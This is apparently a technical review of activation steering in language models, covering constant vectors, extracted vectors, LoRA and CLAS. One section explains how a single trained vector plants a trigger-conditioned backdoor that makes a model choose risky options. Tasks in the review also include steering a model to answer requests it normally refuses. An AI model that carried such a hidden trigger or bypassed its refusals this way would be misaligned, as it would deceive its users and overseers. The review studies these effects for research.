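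They also separated looking something up from the table's contents. First they averaged 24 sets of vectors, each trained on a different table. Adding this average made the model respond with an invented entry 98% of the time. They then froze the average and trained a second set of vectors on one table. With both sets added, the model nearly always returned an entry from that table. The sum of the two sets is still constant, so the frozen model must be using the prompt to select an entry from it.

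LoRA partly learned some rules that constant vectors barely learned at all. In one test, the model had to count the vowels in a list of made-up words, divide by three and report the remainder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. Shift adapters reached 0.36 and 0.37 on two models, while rank-64 LoRAs reached 0.52 and 0.55. A linear readout of the unadapted model's activations was also near chance on this rule. Across six rules and four models, the vectors learned only rules that such a readout could recover. A near-chance readout is therefore a useful sign that a constant vector may fail, though six simple rules are a small sample.

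Dubiński and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a vector to imitate a random neural network. The network has 420 random parameters and turns four integers into four others, so the rule cannot have appeared in the language model's pretraining data. They trained the vector on 48,000 examples and added it to the last prompt token at one layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero.

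| Test inputs | Trained vector | Linear formula | LoRA trained on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New integers from the training range | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| The same integers plus 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| The integers written as words | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The linear formula predicts the outputs directly from the numbers, without a language model. The vector did better than the formula on ordinary test inputs, so adding it had somehow made the frozen model's nonlinear layers approximate part of the rule. The approximation broke down when the inputs changed slightly. LoRA also got worse, but it still did much better than the vector.

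Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% when the right answer was between 0 and 10, as in training. Accuracy was 0% when the right answer was between 11 and 15. LoRAs trained on the same task reached over 95% in the training range.

These vectors had only 2,048 entries and acted at one layer and one token. A vector at every layer might do better, so the experiment doesn't set a limit for all constant offsets, but it shows why a good score on new examples of the same type as the training data can be misleading.

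### Trained vectors against extracted ones

Gröger and colleagues compared their trained vectors with three extraction methods: the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and the average shift caused by examples in the prompt. They tried each at the best single layer and at every layer, and tuned the strength on 200 instructions. The table reports "adherence", which for transformations and maps is the share of exactly correct answers. For French and the two personas, it is how many words the answer shares with the target answer, compared with the base model. For bullet points, a program checks the answer.

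| Behavior | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Echo on a condition | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The comparison favors extraction because the right-hand column reports whichever of six variants scored best on the test instructions. But the word-overlap score favors training, because the trained vectors learned from answers of the same kind as the targets. A model steered with an extracted vector could write a good pirate answer in different words and still score badly, so the low scores on French and the personas may exaggerate the gap.

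Two other results suggest that most of it is real. The extracted vectors almost always failed at copying and at returning the last word, tasks with only one correct answer. On the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where a language model judges the answers on a scale from 0 to 2, Gröger and colleagues obtained 0.867 with trained vectors, 0.914 with LoRA and 0.207 with the best extracted vector. However, the answers from the trained vectors were less relevant to the user's instruction, although they contained the wanted concept far more often.

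A good direction can still fail at the wrong strength. The trained vectors kept at least 90% of their effect when Gröger and colleagues scaled them to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, or rotated them by up to 34 degrees. Half of the effect was gone at 0.61 times the length, at 1.86 times, or at 50 degrees. An extracted vector has to land inside this region without having been optimized for it. (Methods that choose a different strength for each context can do better still, but they are no longer constant offsets.)

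How well extraction works depends on which two sets of activations are compared. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran a base Llama 3.1 8B model and a fine-tuned version of it on the same prompts, then averaged the differences in their activations at one layer and one token. The resulting vector is the part of the fine-tuning's effect that the prompts share. None of these prompts contained a cue that might sway the answer, yet adding the vector to the base model raised the rate at which it followed such cues from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer. A random vector had almost no effect. Since the cues appeared only in the test prompts, the base model's unchanged weights must detect them and produce the response to them.

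Simple preferences can also yield good vectors. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) compared activations under a system prompt such as "You love cats" with activations under a neutral one. Steering with the average difference reproduced much of the prompt's effect, but for 4 of 16 animals, including raccoons and giraffes, it never produced the preference in Qwen2.5-7B.

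Worked examples in the prompt are harder to replace with a constant vector. Gröger and colleagues put four question-and-answer pairs before each query, a form of in-context learning, and recorded the average change this made to the activations. That average alone kept 64% of the examples' gain on traits and 46% on transformations, while LoRA's shared component kept 87% and 89% in the same runs. So in-context learning depends more on the particular input than LoRA does. One possible reason is that the examples stay in the context, where the model can attend to different parts of them for different queries.

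The two constant vectors were also almost perpendicular, although the changes they caused in the activations became more similar in later layers. Different vectors can apparently produce the same behavior. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points also often had low cosine similarity to each other. Low similarity to a known good vector is therefore not enough reason to reject a new one.

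### A fixed vector that waits for a trigger

A fixed vector can produce a conditional behavior, even when the condition seems to call for a gate. In the backdoor experiment from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Gemma 3 12B had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. A single trained vector, added to the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, reached about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, as did LoRA.

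They propose that the vector changes where the last token looks, by shifting its query toward the trigger's key.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with equal scores, so each gets half of the attention. If one is the trigger and the vector raises its score by 3, its share becomes e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. If neither is the trigger and neither key aligns with the vector, the shares stay the same. Suppose also that the trigger's value pushes the model toward risk by 10, other tokens push by 0, and the model chooses the risky option when the total push exceeds 7.

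| Prompt | Attention to the first token | Push toward risk | Choice after adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, ordinary token | 0.50 → 0.95 | 5 → 9.5 | Risky |
| Two ordinary tokens | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 → 0 | Safe |

The vector doesn't have to detect the trigger, because attention compares the changed query with every key in the prompt, and this comparison acts as the gate. The vector needs a stronger effect in longer prompts. Among 100 tokens with equal scores, adding 3 to one token's score raises its share of attention only from 0.01 to 0.17, and reaching 0.95 takes an increase of about 7.5.

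The experimental support for this explanation is preliminary. When the researchers replaced the last token's queries at every layer of the steered model with those from the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working, so the changed queries matter. This doesn't establish the other half of the proposal, that the trigger's value already points toward risk.

The vector and LoRA both scored below the unmodified model on the out-of-distribution test of whether the model would report having a backdoor. Since LoRA failed too, the result doesn't show that a constant vector was too simple. But the backdoor's success extends only to new examples similar to those used in training.

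Moving attention can also damage a model's other abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of an attention head's weight. Steering the queries often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. Removing the parts of the vector that changed attention most let general performance recover but eliminated most of the steering effect. Removing only the parts that moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss of other abilities by a factor of five to seven.

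### Similar inputs that should stay the same

None of these experiments directly measures whether a constant vector can change a model's behavior on some inputs while leaving it the same on very similar ones. In most of them, every test input belongs to the target set. Gröger and colleagues tested each shift adapter on the 16 tasks it wasn't trained on and found an average change in accuracy of −0.004, the same as for a random vector of equal length. But a vector trained on news topics could pass this test and still disrupt other questions about news.

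Their closest test is the conditional echo, where the vectors scored 0.78. That is a single score for exact answers, so it doesn't separate missed echoes from unwanted ones. The risk backdoor has a proper keep set, the prompts without a trigger, but those prompts aren't necessarily close to the trigger.

In the attention example, a harmless phrase that resembles the trigger can also lead the model to make the risky choice. Suppose the phrase has a key similar to the trigger's, so the vector raises its score by 2.5, compared with 3 for the trigger. It then receives 92% of the attention, compared with 95% for the trigger. If its value is also similar, the push toward risk is about 9.2, and the model makes the risky choice. A stronger vector would only bring the two shares closer together.

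In an experiment closer to this case, Dubiński and colleagues used a constant vector to steer a model toward answering in French when the prompt contained a female name. Prompts with male names serve as the difficult keep set. They then trained a second model on number sequences written by the steered one. The second model answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names from the original training set, 8.2% of prompts with new female names, and none of those with male names. This suggests that the vector produced a fairly selective behavior. However, they do not report how often the steered model itself answered in French, and the second model was a LoRA, which can learn to distinguish between prompts on its own.

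The missing experiment for the bank's chatbot is to train one vector on two kinds of examples: requests for investment advice paired with refusals, and questions such as "What is a share?" paired with the original model's answers. The next step is to count the refusals on new messages of both kinds and compare the results with those of a small LoRA trained on the same examples.

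## Finding out why a fixed vector fails

A constant vector can fail for five main reasons. The direction may be badly extracted, the strength may be wrong, or the vector may be added at the wrong layer or token. The model may also be unable to produce the behavior at all, or the behavior may need a change that varies with the input. These problems need different fixes, but any of them can make the model behave as intended on some prompts and not on others.

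### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this symptom separately for each input. They tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of two-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-odds of the answer that showed the behavior over the other answer. They fitted a straight line to the seven points and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the log-odds are −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5.

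An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. A positive mean slope can hide this. For example, if 60% of the questions have a slope of 3 and the rest have −2, the mean is still +1.

The answer format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answers so that "A" and "B" were each the wanted choice equally often, but the models were still easier to steer toward one letter, and the favored letter differed between datasets. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

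If the log-odds were a linear readout of the edited activation, every question would have the same slope. The spread in slopes therefore shows that the later layers respond to the same vector differently on different inputs. A different constant vector might still work, though. Suppose the scores for two questions have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) at the edited layer. To first order, an extracted vector of (0.2, 1) changes them by +2.2 and −1.8, so the second question is anti-steerable. The vector (1, 0) raises both scores by 1. Extraction could easily pick up the second component if that component tracks something irrelevant, such as the answer's position.

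### Fifty behaviors with one recipe

Steerability also varies between behaviors. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviors in five categories, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that asked for opposite or neutral behavior, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. Their steering vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sets of prompts at layer 15, and they added it at the same layer. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100.

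| Category | Example | Trait score, steered | Trait score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Double spacing steered well, but capital letters often scored below the prompted baseline.

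When the prompt named the person, the same Llama model scored 89.1 on public figures, so it had enough knowledge to satisfy the grader. This suggests that these vectors failed to trigger knowledge the model already had. Bas and Novak instead conclude that steering can amplify a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. They acknowledge that other layers might work better for the categories where steering did badly.

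The steering strength may also have been wrong. As it increased, the trait score rose until the strength was low or moderate and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with at least 78.6 and about 88 for prompted answers. The ranking of the categories isn't settled either. In the experiment that varied the strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest trait scores, and personality traits reached lower ones.

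### Five format constraints

RealControlBench, the benchmark that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, includes five constraints that a program can check. To extract a vector for each constraint, they recorded the activation just before the answer to each of 100 questions, with and without an appended instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then steered three models on 200 new questions without the instruction. A response counted as a success only if it met the constraint and a language model judged it coherent and adequate.

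The table gives the success rate in percent for the best of four vector methods, then the rate for simply including the instruction in the prompt. The four methods use the difference of means, two kinds of principal component, and the weights of a linear classifier.

| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 89.5 / 97.5 | 82.5 / 90 | 89 / 88.5 |
| Exactly one sentence | 71 / 94 | 29 / 93 | 13 / 86 |
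| No commas | 31 / 95 | 33 / 91 | 63.5 / 92.5 |
| End with a question | 15 / 94 | 3.5 / 89 | 6 / 89 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 91.5 | 0 / 93.5 |

All four methods produced lowercase text 79 to 89.5% of the time. No steering method got a model to end with a question more than 15.5% of the time, and Qwen already did so 16% of the time without steering. All steering methods scored 0% on the exact closing sentence. Prompting reached at least 86% on all five formats, so the models can produce them.

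A constant vector may still be able to produce the closing sentence, because Cai and colleagues extracted their vectors from differences between prompts and never trained one for this purpose. Extracted vectors also failed at returning the last word of an input, but trained vectors succeeded.

The search over settings was also narrow, covering three layers and five strengths for the four vector methods. Cai and colleagues measured strength relative to the activation's length, and their weakest edit was half as long as the activation. This setting was the best one for lowercase in every case and for ending with a question in nearly every case, so the next step is to try weaker edits. The reported successes are probably a little optimistic, however, because Cai and colleagues chose the best setting on the same 200 questions they used for the final score.

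The closing sentence may still be hard to produce with a constant vector. Lowercase applies to every word, so the same vector can work at every token, but the closing sentence should appear only once, when the answer is complete. Steering would therefore depend on the frozen model recognizing when that is. The prompted results show that the model can do this when the instruction is in its context. Training a vector on questions paired with answers that end in "Hope this helps!" would test whether a vector could also trigger this process.

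### A procedure for separating the causes

The table gives a test for each cause, generally with the tests that take less work first. Researchers have published most of these tests individually. The order and the conclusion in the last row are inferences from their results.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't produce the behavior | Prompt for it, then train a LoRA | No prompt works, and the LoRA fails on new inputs | Published tests |
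| Wrong strength | Try strengths from very weak to the point where the text breaks down | Another strength works on nearly all inputs | Published test |
| Wrong layer or token | Try every layer, and edit prompt tokens, answer tokens or both | The vector works at another place | Published tests |
| Badly extracted direction | Extract from different activations, then train a vector | The new vector works at the same place | Published tests |
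| Real need for a state-dependent change | Fit a vector per input, use true labels in place of a gate's decisions, and train a state-dependent edit | The best trained constant vector fails on new inputs and the state-dependent edit succeeds | Partly published; the conclusion is an inference |

### Checking that the model has the ability

If any prompt produces the behavior reliably, the model has the ability. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a better prompt may exist, so the next step is to train a LoRA and test it on new inputs. Gröger and colleagues found a clear case of missing ability in early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. On science questions, neither trained vectors nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been trained on 105 billion tokens. On text classification, the vectors already raised accuracy from 0.57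 to 0.86 after 9 billion tokens.

Sometimes a LoRA works on new inputs when prompts and trained vectors both fail. The model may then be learning a rule it didn't have, as it partly did when trained with LoRA to count vowels. If so, the missing ability and the need for a state-dependent change are the same problem, because the edit has to supply a computation that varies with the input.

### Testing the strength, layer and token

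A strength sweep should record the result for each input as well as the average. Suppose one prompt gives good answers at strengths from 1 to 3 and another at strengths from 2 to 5. Any strength from 2 to 3 works for both, but if a third prompt needs at least 4, no single strength works for all three with this direction. That would be a reason to compute the strength from the input, but a better direction could widen the ranges and should be tried first. This reading of the ranges is an inference, though the sweep itself is standard. The best strength can also change with the amount of data used to extract the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors extracted from more examples worked at higher strengths before the quality collapsed.

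*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) ran the per-input version of the test for layers. It used difference-of-means vectors on 13 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues' study, measured steerability at every layer for every question, and picked the best layer for each question. Compared with using the best single layer for the whole dataset, this raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama 2 7B and 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in the 32-layer Llama model and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen model.

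These gains are the most that choosing the layer can achieve with those vectors, because the choice used the correct answer to each question. Picking the best of 32 results also raises the score even when the layers differ only by chance. Although the study did not include it, a sensible control would be to repeat the selection with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors gain nearly as much, the spread of best layers means little.

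The token test is simpler. It applies the same vector to the prompt only, to the answer only, and to both. The prompt-only run is especially worth trying because LoRA had most of its effect at the prompt tokens.

### Testing the direction

Where an experimenter records activations can matter as much as where they add the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors from six kinds of recordings and added them in the same way, searching over layers and strengths for each kind. They tested three models on 20 target behaviors, including mentioning coffee, using many emoji and refusing. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over an answer that already showed the behavior.

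Ye and colleagues propose that the activations useful for steering come just before the behavior, because activations from a finished answer mostly reflect what has already happened. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the work is largely done once the answer appears. Activations from before the answer steered the model far better than those from the finished answer.

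Ye and colleagues also improved the recordings with "tail subtraction". They recorded an activation with an instruction, worked examples, a new question and the start of its answer in the context. Then they recorded it again with only the question and the start of the answer, and subtracted the second recording from the first. This removes much of what any answer to that question would have in common. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors based on averages succeeded 28.8% of the time with no subtraction, 60.1% with ordinary negative examples subtracted, and 86.3% with tail subtraction.

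This repair may not help much with RealControlBench, because Cai and colleagues already recorded activations just before the answer and subtracted those for the same question without the instruction. The closing sentence, though, comes at the end of the answer, so recording the activation just before that sentence is worth trying. But a vector that pushes toward "Hope this helps!" at every token might make the model say it too early.

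Before any steering, the recordings can also show signs that a fixed vector may fail. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun compared the activation difference within each pair of prompts with the average difference, across 36 datasets. When the individual differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had larger effects and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. Steering also worked better when the two classes were well separated relative to their spread. Collecting more pairs has limited value, since for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500.

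Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviors. The two results may differ because Bas and Novak used the raw size of the difference, which doesn't account for spread, and graded open-ended answers instead of multiple-choice ones. These measures describe extracted vectors, so a poor value isn't a reason to rule out training a vector instead.

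Steering can also fail when activations separate the two sets of prompts well. For the closing sentence, 650 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B perfectly distinguished prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. But when Cai and colleagues edited 48 of the top-scoring heads, the success rate was still 0%. The instruction itself makes the two sets easy to tell apart, so a classifier can succeed without finding anything that controls the ending.

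The most informative test of the direction is to train a vector at the same layer and tokens as the extracted one, trying several learning rates and using new inputs for the final score. If the trained vector works, the extraction was at fault. Extraction can go wrong by capturing a second trait along with the intended one. Gröger and colleagues rotated trained trait vectors toward the vector for another trait and found that half of the effect was gone at 26 degrees, about half the angle needed for the same loss in their general rotation test.

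### Testing for a real need to vary the edit

If a well-tuned trained vector still fails on some inputs, the next step is to fit a separate vector for each input and measure how much the vectors differ. This test is mostly an inference, although parts of it resemble published work. Braun's comparison of pairs measures the spread of extracted differences, and Gröger and colleagues measured the spread of the changes LoRA makes.

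A vector fitted to one prompt can force that prompt's answer, so it is better to fit each vector to a small group of rephrasings and test it on different ones. Very different vectors can also produce the same behavior, so separately fitted vectors may differ widely even when one vector would work for every input. Starting each fit from the shared trained vector and penalizing distance from it limits this variation.

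Each row shows a toy case with vectors fitted to two groups of inputs. The shared fraction is the fraction of the vectors' squared length that their average accounts for, calculated the same way as for the changes made by fine-tuning.

| Fitted vectors | Shared fraction | Simplest edit to try |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 90% | Constant offset |
| (3, 0) and (0, 0) | 50% | Gate |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 50% | Two directions, chosen by the input |
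| (3, 0) and (−3, 0) | 0% | One direction with a sign computed from the input |

The second and third rows have the same shared fraction but need different edits, so the pattern of the vectors matters as well as the fraction. Even a low fraction doesn't prove that the edit needs to vary. A more direct check is to apply each group's vector to all the other groups. If one vector works on every group, the edit can stay fixed.

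Gadgil and colleagues' results show why the comparison has to include a trained constant vector. They tested Learn to Steer, a method in which a small network predicts a different vector for each input. At a fixed layer, it raised the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction from 75% to 90% in Llama 2 7B, and from 83% to 88% in Qwen 1.5 14B. But the constant vector in this comparison was extracted rather than trained, so the improvement could come from adapting to the input, from better directions overall, or from both.

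If the edit already has a gate, replacing its decisions with the true labels shows how much of the failure comes from the gate. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind for a method that predicts whether to add or subtract a steering direction for each input. The test compares the gain from the predicted signs with the gain from the correct signs, keeping the rest of the system the same.

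For the bank's chatbot, the experimenter would label each test message by hand and add the refusal vector only to requests for investment advice. Suppose the chatbot declines 96% of those requests when the hand labels determine where the vector is added, but only 70% when the real gate does. Then the vector works, and the gate is missing too many requests. If the rate is 70% even with the hand labels, a better gate won't help, and the direction, strength or location of the edit needs to change.

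The keep set always passes this test because the labels prevent any edit to it. So a good result shows that an accurate gate would be enough, but not that the chatbot needs one. Finding out whether it needs one still requires training a constant vector on both sets of messages and adding the gated version to the comparison.

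## Varying the strength or layer of a fixed direction

If the best constant vector still fails on some inputs, the smallest next step is to keep the direction fixed and use the current activation to compute how much of it to add. This takes one extra linear readout per layer.

### How CLAS computes the strength

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, starts from an extracted direction v of length one at each layer. At every token, it replaces h with

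h + (w·h + w₀)v,

where each layer has its own trained sensing vector, made up of w and w₀. Rearranging gives

(I + vwᵀ)h + w₀v.

Here I is the identity matrix, and vwᵀ is a rank-one matrix that maps h to (w·h)v. CLAS is therefore an affine map whose matrix differs from the identity by a rank-one term.

If w = kv for some number k, CLAS changes the activation's component along v from s to (1 + k)s + w₀. The slope, 1 + k, can take any value, whereas a constant offset always gives a slope of 1. With k = −0.5 and w₀ = 2, a component of 0 rises by 2, a component of 4 stays the same and a component of 6 falls by 1, so the edit adds less when the activation already contains more of the direction. If w points in a different direction, the strength can depend on something unrelated to v, such as which part of the answer the model is writing.

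Training uses two small datasets. The direction comes from at most 200 prompts, labeled by whether they contain the concept. Hsu and colleagues mostly extract it with a Recursive Feature Machine, a nonlinear classifier, by taking the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. The sensing vectors come from 10 prompts that don't mention the wanted behavior, each paired with an answer that shows it. These vectors start at zero, so the model is initially unedited, and gradient descent then makes the wanted answers more likely. This took an average of 168 seconds per task on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about an hour to search for a fixed strength.

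### Results on eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks and four models, with 50 new prompts per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 10 of the tasks. It leaves out the task of answering requests that the model normally refuses, where LoRA and ReFT succeeded at most 2% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
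| CLAS | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| Rank-1 ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| Same directions, fixed strength | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

CLAS beat the fixed strength by 6 to 22 points, but varying the strength was not enough by itself. DSAS, which multiplies one fixed strength by a classifier's output at each layer, stayed within three points of the fixed strength on every model when it used the same directions.

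CLAS's advantage over LoRA and ReFT depends on having very little data. Across all 11 tasks on Qwen, CLAS led LoRA by 15 points with 10 example answers but by only 1 point with 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA led by 4.5 points with 100 examples. CLAS also used the labeled prompts, and the other two methods did not. On Qwen, asking for the behavior in the prompt worked about as well as CLAS, averaging 86.8% on the 10 tasks in the table.

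The gain over a fixed strength varied greatly between tasks. These are averages over the four models.

| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 | +35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42.0 | 76.0 | +34.0 |
| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 | +21.8 |
| Truthful question answering | 58.5 | 79.5 | +21.0 |
| Answering normally refused requests | 62.0 | 80.3 | +18.3 |
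| Adding a personal summary | 55.8 | 64.8 | +9.0 |
| Writing code in C++ | 57.0 | 62.5 | +5.5 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 90.8 | +3.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 | +1.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 | −0.5 |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 | −4.8 |

With so few test prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because positive sentiment and ornate vocabulary need much the same adjustment at every word, while a translation or a chain of reasoning probably needs different adjustments at different points.

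The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On avoiding repetition, CLAS raised Qwen's accuracy from 10% to 96%, but Llama 3.1 70B already reached 94% with a fixed strength. On translation, CLAS made the smallest model worse (8%, compared with 21%), and LoRA beat CLAS on all four models.

### Is the gain from context or from separate strengths per layer?

CLAS uses a separate strength for each layer and varies it with the activation, whereas the fixed-strength baseline uses one number for all layers. Hsu and colleagues partly separate these two differences by training fixed strengths on the same 10 examples, and they report the results for all 11 tasks in an appendix table.

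| Strength | How it was chosen | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all layers | Gradient descent | 32.1 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 47.6 |
| One per layer | Gradient descent | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Computed from h (CLAS) | Gradient descent | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| One for all layers | Search over answers | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

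Separate strengths per layer added 3 to 8 points, and computing them from the activation added another 23 to 37. This suggests that most of the gain comes from context, but gradient descent found poor fixed strengths, and a simple search over a single number did much better. Hsu and colleagues think this is because gradient descent optimizes for particular answers, while the search can settle on any answer that scores well. Nobody searched for the best fixed strength at each layer, so the second row may understate how well such strengths can work.

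The sensing vector can also learn a constant, just as LoRA does. If μ is the average activation at a layer, the strength includes a term, w·μ + w₀, that is the same for every token. This term could account for much of the strength because μ is usually long. One could test this by training CLAS, replacing each layer's strength with its average and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy hardly fell, the varying part would be unnecessary.

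The comparison also doesn't include a constant vector trained at each layer. Such a vector has about as many trained parameters as a sensing vector, and it matched LoRA on Gröger and colleagues' tasks. CLAS improves on extracted vectors applied at a fixed strength, but these results don't show that its tasks need a state-dependent edit.

A separate group, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), found a similar advantage in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They tested CLAS on nine models, with nine target languages and 14 behaviors such as humor and formality, and it beat a constant strength on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. Their baseline again used the same strength at every layer, so the same question remains. They also had to add a penalty to the training loss to pull each computed strength toward the best constant one. Without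 it, the strengths could shrink to almost nothing, and performance fell substantially.

Computed strengths helped more when Gurgurov and colleagues steered toward a language and a behavior at the same time. Each edit changes the activation that the other edit's strength is computed from, so readouts trained separately may give the wrong strengths when used together. Average scores were 49.6 with constant strengths, 64.8 with separately trained readouts, 72.4 with prompting, and 82.5 with readouts trained together.

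### Opposite edits in one answer

A clearer case for varying the strength is an experiment in which the edit had to change sign partway through an answer. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a record with three fields: two edited versions of a document and an exact copy. The first version had to be negative and the second positive, although the prompt didn't include this requirement. In another task, the two versions had to use simple and complex vocabulary, and in a third, they had to be a wordy version and a summary. For each task, they used one direction per layer, with negative strengths for the first field and positive ones for the second.

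None of the 40 fixed strengths tested did well on both fields, and large ones often broke the format. CLAS, which learned from 10 examples, did well on both in all four models, and its copies were usually almost identical to the original document. The sensing vector can distinguish the fields because attention brings information about the current field into each token's activation.

This rules out a fixed strength along those directions, at least in the range tested. A differently trained constant vector might still work, though Hsu and colleagues did not train one. The frozen model already tracks which field it is writing, so a vector could perhaps trigger a general tendency to make the first version negative and the second positive.

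### Why random directions work

The extracted direction often matters less than expected. Hsu and colleagues replaced it at each layer with either a random direction or a single entry of the activation (one "neuron"), and trained the sensing vectors as before. The table gives the gain over the unedited model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Task | CLAS, extracted direction | CLAS, random direction | CLAS, one neuron | Fixed strength, random direction |
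|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | +89 | +90 | +92 | +32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +52 | +50 | +57 | −2 |
| Translation | +47 | +56 | +57 | +2 |
| Ornate vocabulary | +70 | +7 | +11 | 0 |
| Adding a personal summary | +33 | +6 | +1 | −4 |

Random directions did about as well as extracted ones on six of the 11 tasks, including the four where CLAS improved most over a fixed strength.

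The gradients from the small-edit analysis suggest how this can happen. Suppose moving along a random direction changes the score for the wanted next word by +0.1 per unit at one token and −0.1 per unit at another. A constant strength of 10 raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If the readout instead gives strengths of +10 and −10, both scores rise by 1. Many small effects like these can add up across dozens of layers, even though the direction is unrelated to the task.

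This weakens the usual interpretation of CLAS as a known concept applied in varying amounts. On tasks such as translation, the trained readout seems to account for most of the effect. The extracted directions are still useful for detecting concepts. Averaged over layers, they identified whether a prompt contained the concept with 93 to 97% accuracy, compared with 64 to 69% for random directions and single neurons.

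### Damage to other tasks

Steering with a computed strength can still harm other behavior. Hsu and colleagues steered the models toward three of the tasks, one at a time, then tested them on all 11 tasks with prompts that explicitly asked for each one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the tasks and models.

| Steered toward | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
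|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | −3 | −8 | −3 | −7 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −13 | −5 | −20 | −27 |
| Answering normally refused requests | −9 | −2 | −59 | −53 |

For refusing toxic requests, the fixed strength worked better than CLAS because it produced refusals as often and did less damage. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering toward refusal lowered accuracy on truthful question answering by 88 points with CLAS and by 6 with a fixed strength.

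The training data probably explain part of this. They contained only prompts on which the behavior should change, so the sensing vector was never trained to give a strength of zero on other prompts. An obvious remedy would be to add keep-set prompts paired with the original model's answers, but Hsu and colleagues did not test this.

### Prompting as steering with a varying strength

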